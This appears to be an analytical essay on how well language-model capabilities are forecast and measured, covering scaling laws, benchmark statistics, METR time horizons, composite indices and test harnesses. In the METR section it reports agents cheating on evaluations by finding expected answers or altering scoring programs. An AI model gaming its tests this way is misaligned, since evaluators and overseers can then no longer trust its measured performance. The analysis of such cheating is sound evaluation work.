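They also gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a prompt describing the emergency. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They report in an appendix that a longer prompt, which made the task more explicit, produced entertaining but no more helpful results. Today's chatbots answer the question without difficulty. Their answers include advice not to run, and can explain how to use the sticks to look larger or keep the bear at a distance.

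The story depends on an assumption about how much of the world text can convey. The octopus overheard one pair of friends, while a modern model learns from a large share of everything people have published, including advice on bears. A model that has never encountered a bear can still combine that advice usefully. Bender and Koller's definition still allows them to deny that this is understanding, but if every test a model passes is afterward judged not sensitive enough, their argument can no longer be used to predict performance.

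Experiments on small models also complicate the claim that a system trained on form alone cannot learn anything about what the form refers to. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on records of moves in the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, but the researchers found a representation of one inside it. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions of the next move changed to match. Othello is a favourable case because the moves completely determine the position, whereas no text fully determines what a bear is like.

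Current chatbots are not a clean test of the original claim, partly because many of them also learn from images. Their training on code differs too. In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from Java programs without ever seeing what any of them does, whereas developers now reward models when the code they write runs correctly. The strict claim about form alone remains open, but it applies to fewer and fewer of the systems that people use.

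Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made a more specific prediction in *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2021). They held that deep neural networks could not work out what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", or in the same sentence with "quick" instead of "slow". They wrongly assumed that somebody would have to build in the necessary knowledge of the world by hand, and they doubted that engineers could do this. ChatGPT got both versions right in early 2023, though it still failed a slightly harder one.

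### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that models that write one token after another are bound to fail at long answers. If each step has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* steps is correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 steps, this is about 0.00004, or one chance in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. If a model that has gone wrong instead has a 20% chance of correcting itself at each step, then as the answer gets longer, the fraction of the time it is off course levels off at *e*/(*e* + 0.2), which is under 5%. The 20% figure is invented, but any fixed chance of recovery stops the probability of success from falling towards zero.

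Later models do recover from mistakes. Reasoning models often write that an earlier step was wrong and try again, and they generally do better at mathematics when they write more. Writing more helps even on a trivial task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and reliably found the one D. Under LeCun's formula, R1's longer answer should have been less reliable.

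Even if a model cannot recover from its mistakes, the formula is a weaker objection than it looks. At an error rate of 1% per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.1%, that rises to about 690, so developers can extend the length of the tasks a model can complete by improving its accuracy. The objection still has some force for agents, which succeed less often on longer tasks, and for any task in which a mistake cannot be undone.

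### An experiment that people took for a proof

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution procedure barely helped.

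Many readers took this as proof that language models cannot reason. The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, raised two main objections. The first was that the models had to write out every move, and a tower of *n* disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models produced one that worked. The second was that some of the river-crossing puzzles the study counted as failures had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of travellers cannot all get across in a boat that holds three.

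Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its objection about impossible puzzles is still correct, and it invalidates the results on those puzzles. Its objection about length explains only part of the remaining results. Models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight to ten disks, when the complete list of moves would still have fitted in their output. Length also cannot explain why one model could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but not a river crossing that takes 11.

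The scoring also matters. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will produce a perfect ten-disk solution, which takes 1,023 moves, in only about 36% of attempts. With 15 disks it will practically never succeed. Scores can therefore fall to zero even when accuracy on each move stays high. The study is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in writing, and that they did not increase their effort when they needed to. It does not establish whether they could reason, or what a model can do when it can write and run a program.

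### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

The most successful predictions about language models come from scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to *N*^−0.076 as its size *N* grows, provided that data and computing power are not the limit. A model ten times larger has an error about 16% lower. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI used a similar law to accurately predict the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also successfully predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems.

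Predicting other abilities proved harder. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes a test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists many tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It calls these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results.

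Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way tasks were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, a model that gets 80% of them right will solve the task 11% of the time. A model that gets 95% right will solve it 60% of the time, and one that gets 99% right will solve it 90% of the time. The score can therefore rise sharply while the underlying skill improves gradually. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, they found that more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss.

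This explains many of the jumps, but it does not make them harmless or easy to predict. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number has no use for nine correct digits, so the jump in usefulness is real. A forecaster could have predicted it only by measuring the accuracy of individual tokens in smaller models and knowing how those accuracies combine in the full task. The two sides disagree about which measurements to extrapolate, and the lesson for forecasters is to prefer scores that give partial credit.

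### What forecasters expected

When there is no formula, people usually rely on expert judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its 2025 review compared their forecasts on four questions about AI benchmarks with what happened. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. One question was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level results in July 2025.

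Four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, because a forecaster who underestimated the general pace of progress would have got all four wrong in the same direction. The experts did better than the generalists but were still too cautious.

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk is a more serious case, because the forecast was part of a judgement about danger. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in a given year. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that an AI model could match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. The median expert did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. According to the institute's later work with SecureBio,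 the biosecurity organisation that led the work of developing the test, OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025.

The experts need not now accept the higher figure, because a model passing the test five years early could mean either that the danger is greater or that the test is a poorer guide to danger than it seemed. Only experiments with novices, not scores on written questions, can show whether a novice could use the model's help in a laboratory. But the experts had treated something that was about to happen, or had already happened, as a future possibility, so a government that relied on their dates would have planned for the wrong decade.

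Other predictions have overestimated AI. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His prediction also left out the rest of a radiologist's job, such as advising other doctors and talking to patients.

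In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it works with, but it was not true of the software industry as a whole. The prediction depended on other companies adopting the tools as quickly as the people who build them.

In these cases, some forecasters underestimated models' test scores, and others overestimated how much people's work would change. The pattern may be real, since a model can improve much faster than a hospital can reorganise. But the overestimates are famous remarks that critics picked out afterwards, whereas the tournament recorded everyone's answers in advance. The evidence that experts underestimated progress on benchmarks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overestimate its effects.

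## What a benchmark score shows

Experts underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model has an ability. People choose the tasks, decide which answers are right and turn the results into one number. A mistake at any of these stages can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### From a task to a published number

| Stage | What the testers do | What can go wrong |
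|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Write or collect tasks that should require the ability | The tasks require something else, or only the easy part of it |
| Fixing the answers | Supply a reference answer, an automatic test or a list of criteria | The answer is wrong, or the test rejects good work |
| Running the model | Give it each task with a prompt, tools and a limit on output | The model saw the task in training, or the setup holds it back |
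| Grading | Compare answers, run the tests or ask another model to judge | The judge errs, or the model passes by cheating |
| Combining results | Average over tasks, and sometimes over benchmarks | Chance moves the score, or the average hides a weakness |

Grading rules vary widely between benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes the nine benchmarks that the company combines into its Intelligence Index. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model works at a computer's command line and succeeds if the result passes a set of automatic tests. In HLE-Diamond, another language model checks whether an answer matches the reference answer. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. In AutomationBench-AA, a model operates business software and gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule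 along the way. Because of these differences, a model can score 60% on one benchmark and 30% on another without being worse at the second kind of work.

AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, uses Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, instead of percentages. The ratings are based on comparisons of two models' work at a time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 90 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the standard Elo formula, a 90-point lead corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons, so the older model would still win more than a third of them.

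### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model solves 24 of 50 tasks, or 48%. Those 50 are a sample of the tasks that the testers could have written, and a different 50 would probably have given a different score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.48 and *n* = 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 62%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

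Good hard tasks are expensive to write, so many hard benchmarks are small. The 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond give a margin of error of about 3 points for a model that scores 50%. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 problems from CritPt v2, a benchmark of research-level physics, which gives a margin of more than 15 points. It runs each problem five times, which averages out the model's variation between attempts but doesn't reduce the error from sampling only 40 problems.

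Comparing two models on the same tasks requires a different calculation, because tasks that are hard for one are often hard for the other. Suppose a second model solves 28 of the 50. If it solved the same 24 as the first model and four more, the models differ on only four tasks, all in the second's favour. Two equally good models that differed on four tasks would split this unevenly about one time in eight. But if the second model solved 14 tasks that the first missed, and missed 10 that the first solved, they differ on 24 tasks, and two equally good models would split those at least this unevenly more than half the time. Someone who sees only the scores of 48% and 56% cannot tell which of these happened.

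Selective reporting makes chance errors worse. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each on its own random set of 50 tasks, and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 11 points too high on average. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

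*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Even a correct margin of error covers only the chance involved in which tasks were sampled. If all the tasks measure the wrong thing, adding more of them makes the score more precise without fixing that problem.

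### Whether the tasks measure the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to use questionnaires to infer traits they cannot observe. Kearns points out that people want to know whether a model can do mathematics, because they may want it to file a tax return or teach a child, and that hardly anyone cares how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. A benchmark score can fail to reflect the broader ability. Kearns cites studies in which models' scores shifted drastically when a question was reworded or when the names in an arithmetic problem were changed, even though the names should not matter in a test of arithmetic.

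Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with some evidence of construct validity. The rest may still be good tests, but their makers presented no such evidence.

Researchers have begun to measure validity with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. They use it to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. If models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on others, but not on tests of law, the mathematics benchmarks probably measure something in common. But with language models, the strongest factor may be size, since larger models do better at almost everything.

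Kearns tries to separate the two with a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some measurement error. He fitted this to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The fitted model predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set better than an alternative based on scaling laws did. Zhu reports that in a later version of the work, removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Scale therefore accounted for a good part of the apparent agreement between benchmarks, but much of it remained.

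Zhu applies similar methods to frontier models, using release dates instead of model sizes because developers rarely publish the sizes. He asks whether "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid professional work, measure anything that academic ones do not. His data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and include 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks he studied. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor.

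He ran two tests of validity, which gave conflicting results. In the first, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. In the second, he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With the linear methods that fitted best, three factors gave somewhat more accurate predictions than a single general factor, for both economic and academic benchmarks. The single factor was more accurate with methods based on decision trees.

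The safest reading is that the scores reflect more than one ability, but that benchmarks labelled "economic" do not measure a separate one. A company choosing a model for office work may learn little more from its rank on such a benchmark than from a general ranking. Zhu's tests also compare benchmarks only with one another. If all twelve reward quick answers to well-defined questions, their scores will agree closely but still be poor guides to how a model handles less clearly defined work.

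### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model changes a project's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by paying programmers to remove bad tasks from a larger benchmark, so its tasks had already been checked more than most.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to be faulty, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but 82 tasks are still a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, meaning that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI, a research institute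 that tracks AI progress, later rated the benchmark "Flawed".

The two faults make each other worse. A badly written test may fail a model that works out its own correct solution, but will pass one that has memorized the original programmer's solution. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memorization rather than skill.

Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks are impossible to pass because their answer keys are wrong. A model that can solve 20% of the sound tasks fails 82 tasks, and the faulty ones are about 12% of those failures. A model that can solve 95% of the sound tasks fails 14 or 15, and the faulty ones are about 69%. People who study what the best models still cannot do may end up studying mistakes in the test.

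This happened on a large scale with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors are hard to avoid because few people can check the answers. While models failed nearly every problem, a correct answer marked wrong because of an error in the answer key looked like another failure.

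Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination, and five of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index are private. But outsiders can't check a private benchmark for faulty tasks the way OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, so users have to trust its owner to find them.

### When the best models reach the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded up to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

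The first score is from the original 50 problems and the second is from the corrected set of 43, so the corrections could explain part of the rise, but not most of it. Even if errors in the answer key had hidden correct solutions to 42% of the problems, which is very unlikely, the best score at launch would have been under 50%.

A saturated benchmark still gives a lower bound on a model's ability. Astra's score shows that it can solve most problems of this kind when they have a definite answer that a computer can check. The score does not show how much harder the problems could get before Astra failed, or whether Astra can choose a worthwhile problem to work on.

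Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Testers respond by replacing old tasks with harder ones. Artificial Analysis, for example, now lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as "legacy" tests outside its index. Replacing tasks keeps the index useful for comparing current models but makes it harder to compare them with earlier ones.

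### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure that can cover easy and difficult tasks on the same scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
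2. It pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
3. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR looks for signs of cheating, and human reviewers check suspicious attempts.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
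5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two values determine *b*. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so *b* × log₂(289/27) equals the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Since log₂(289/27) is about 3.42, *b* is about 0.4. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

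| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Extending the same curve to 99% gives a time horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% values. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

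A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish faster, so a time horizon of two hours does not mean that an agent can work by itself for two hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes the figure as the longest task a model can complete, which is also incorrect. A model's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

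#### How firm the estimates are

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves. It has few very long tasks, so its estimates for the best models are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

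The shape of the curve can mislead too. One reader of METR's results for Opus 4.5 noted that the model had solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours but about half of those that take four to sixteen, although the curve predicts less success on longer tasks. The model had also failed some tasks that take less than a minute. Such failures flatten the curve and can lower the 80% value, even though they are weak evidence about how the model does on half-hour tasks.

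In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside this range difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, about 40, so most of the gain between them fell in the easy range. The later rise to 12 hours fell outside it, so each doubling during that rise probably represents a larger improvement.

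Changing the tasks also changes the results. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. Although the models had not changed, the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The finding that time horizons have grown exponentially held after both revisions, but small differences between models deserve little confidence.

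Cheating is a newer problem. An agent may find the expected answers or alter the program that scores its work. Suppose that in ten attempts it solves five tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if the testers count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 71% if they discard the attempts in which it cheated. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it obtained three incompatible time horizons, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. None of the scoring rules is obviously right. An agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, and its readiness to cheat matters for risk whatever its capability.

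#### What a time horizon leaves out

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can't learn much from METR's chart because its tasks are too artificial and its sample of people is too small and unrepresentative. A computer scores every task, so few require judgement. None involves other agents, and few have meaningful penalties for mistakes or limits on resources.

METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It says its agents do worse on messier tasks and its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project. If all the human times were three times too long, every time horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The criticism therefore weakens claims about what a model can do now more than claims about how fast models are improving. Unrealistic tasks could distort both kinds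 of claim if developers find it easier to train models on work that a computer can score.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. Naam calculates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. He thinks an expert's background knowledge could account for up to a tenfold difference, which would still leave the benchmark-based estimates three or four times longer. His estimates are less certain than they look, because he converts a general capability score into a time horizon and compares it with tasks that were not timed using METR's method. But a gap this large makes it unsafe to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary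 work.

METR has since tried to fill some of the gaps. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but Witkin said the original chart left out tasks like these, and the results are what he would have expected.

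### Many benchmarks in one number

Composite indices combine several benchmarks, so a fault in any one of them matters less. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses a curve much like METR's. In simplified form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Human times play no part. A computer program estimates all three quantities together by finding the values that best fit the known scores.

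This makes it possible to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 link the other scores. New benchmarks can then replace saturated ones without breaking the series. Zhu describes an early application by Ho and colleagues, who placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale.

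According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. An ECI point has no meaning by itself, but Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. The agreement is some evidence that neither trend is peculiar to one set of tasks, but the rule is based on models in METR's sample, and both measures rely mainly on tasks with clear answers.

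Small differences in the index are weak grounds for ranking one model above another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and OpenAI's o3, released about two weeks later, scored 147.1, but their 90% confidence intervals overlap from 145.3 to 147.3.

A single score also ranks models on one scale, although they often have different strengths. Epoch's breakdown of GPT-6 Astra's results showed it ahead in mathematics but behind in software engineering. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's office work was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's in analytical quality but worse in presentation. Someone who needs slides for a client might reasonably prefer Sol, the older model, even though Astra has the higher overall score.

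An index's total score also depends on how it weights its tests. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises guessing, Astra's hallucination rate was 51% at its maximum setting, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The current Artificial Analysis index gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so a drop of 41 points would add about two points to the total, which can be enough to change the order of the leading models. In late November, the commentator Zvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum setting, but that the leading models were tied at 62 when it ran one setting lower.

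An index ranks models against one another, so even a clear lead may be weak evidence that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Researchers now use composite indices as evidence in some of the most serious arguments about AI risk. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and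 ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

The index can show that scores rose faster but not why. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites economists who think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR also relied on interviews and informal polls, in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A twelvefold gain in personal productivity is hard to compare with a 1.9-fold increase in an index's growth rate, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. The case that AI is accelerating AI research therefore depends less on the benchmark trend than on evidence about how Anthropic's researchers work.

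## How the test setup changes the result

After choosing the tasks and the scoring, testers still have to choose the prompt, the tools, the surrounding software and how long the model may work. These choices can change a score as much as a new model does. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark on the same day.

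### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, and fewer is better.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and when a conversation gets long, it replaces earlier material with a summary, which is called compaction.

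| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The difference in effort settings explains almost none of the gap between the two headline scores. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, it did far better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and it cost less to run.

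OpenAI had investigated the cause two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, Sol could no longer see its oldest moves either. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in the setup that produces higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

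Lost reasoning might also explain the oddest figures in the table, which show Astra doing worse in the Standard harness at low effort than with no reasoning. A model loses its private reasoning after each move, but with reasoning turned off, it may put more into its notes. This is only a guess, and ARC Prize does not offer an explanation.

The two harnesses measure different things, so neither score alone fully measures Astra's capability. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should be able to succeed in it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, so the higher score better indicates what users can get from Astra.

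People get confused when they compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but comparing 7.8% with 99.9% also credits the new model with gains that came from the harness.

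ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program for predicting the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help. The games also all have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of the work people want from AI.

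### Elicitation, step by step

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, treats elicitation as a form of experiment. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. AISI's researchers follow a shared checklist to make results easier to compare. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, try a range of prompts and tools, and report both what worked and what did not.

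The main danger in this process is tuning the setup to the test. If testers try dozens of prompts on the same tasks and report the best result, part of the gain will be luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets:

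1. Testers explore the model's behaviour by hand on two to five tasks.
2. They adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks.
3. They fix the setup and run it on the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at during tuning. Only this score counts.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small benchmarks. Careful elicitation can make a result fairer, but applying these percentages to 50 tasks would leave only 10 to 15 for the final score. If a model solved half of those, its score would have a margin of error of at least 25 percentage points.

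| Technique | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Clearer instructions, or a request to plan and break up the task | Testers' time, often again for each new model |
| Tools | A command line, a Python interpreter or web access | A secure environment, and checks that the model is not looking up the answers |
| Scaffold | Memory, a routine for revising work, or several copies of the model that criticise one another | Engineering work and extra computation |
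| Reasoning budget | More tokens for thinking, acting and checking | Money and time |
| Repeated tries | More chances of success | The price of every attempt, and a way to recognise the successful one |
| Further training | Practice in using tools or in the task itself | Training data, computing power and access to the model |

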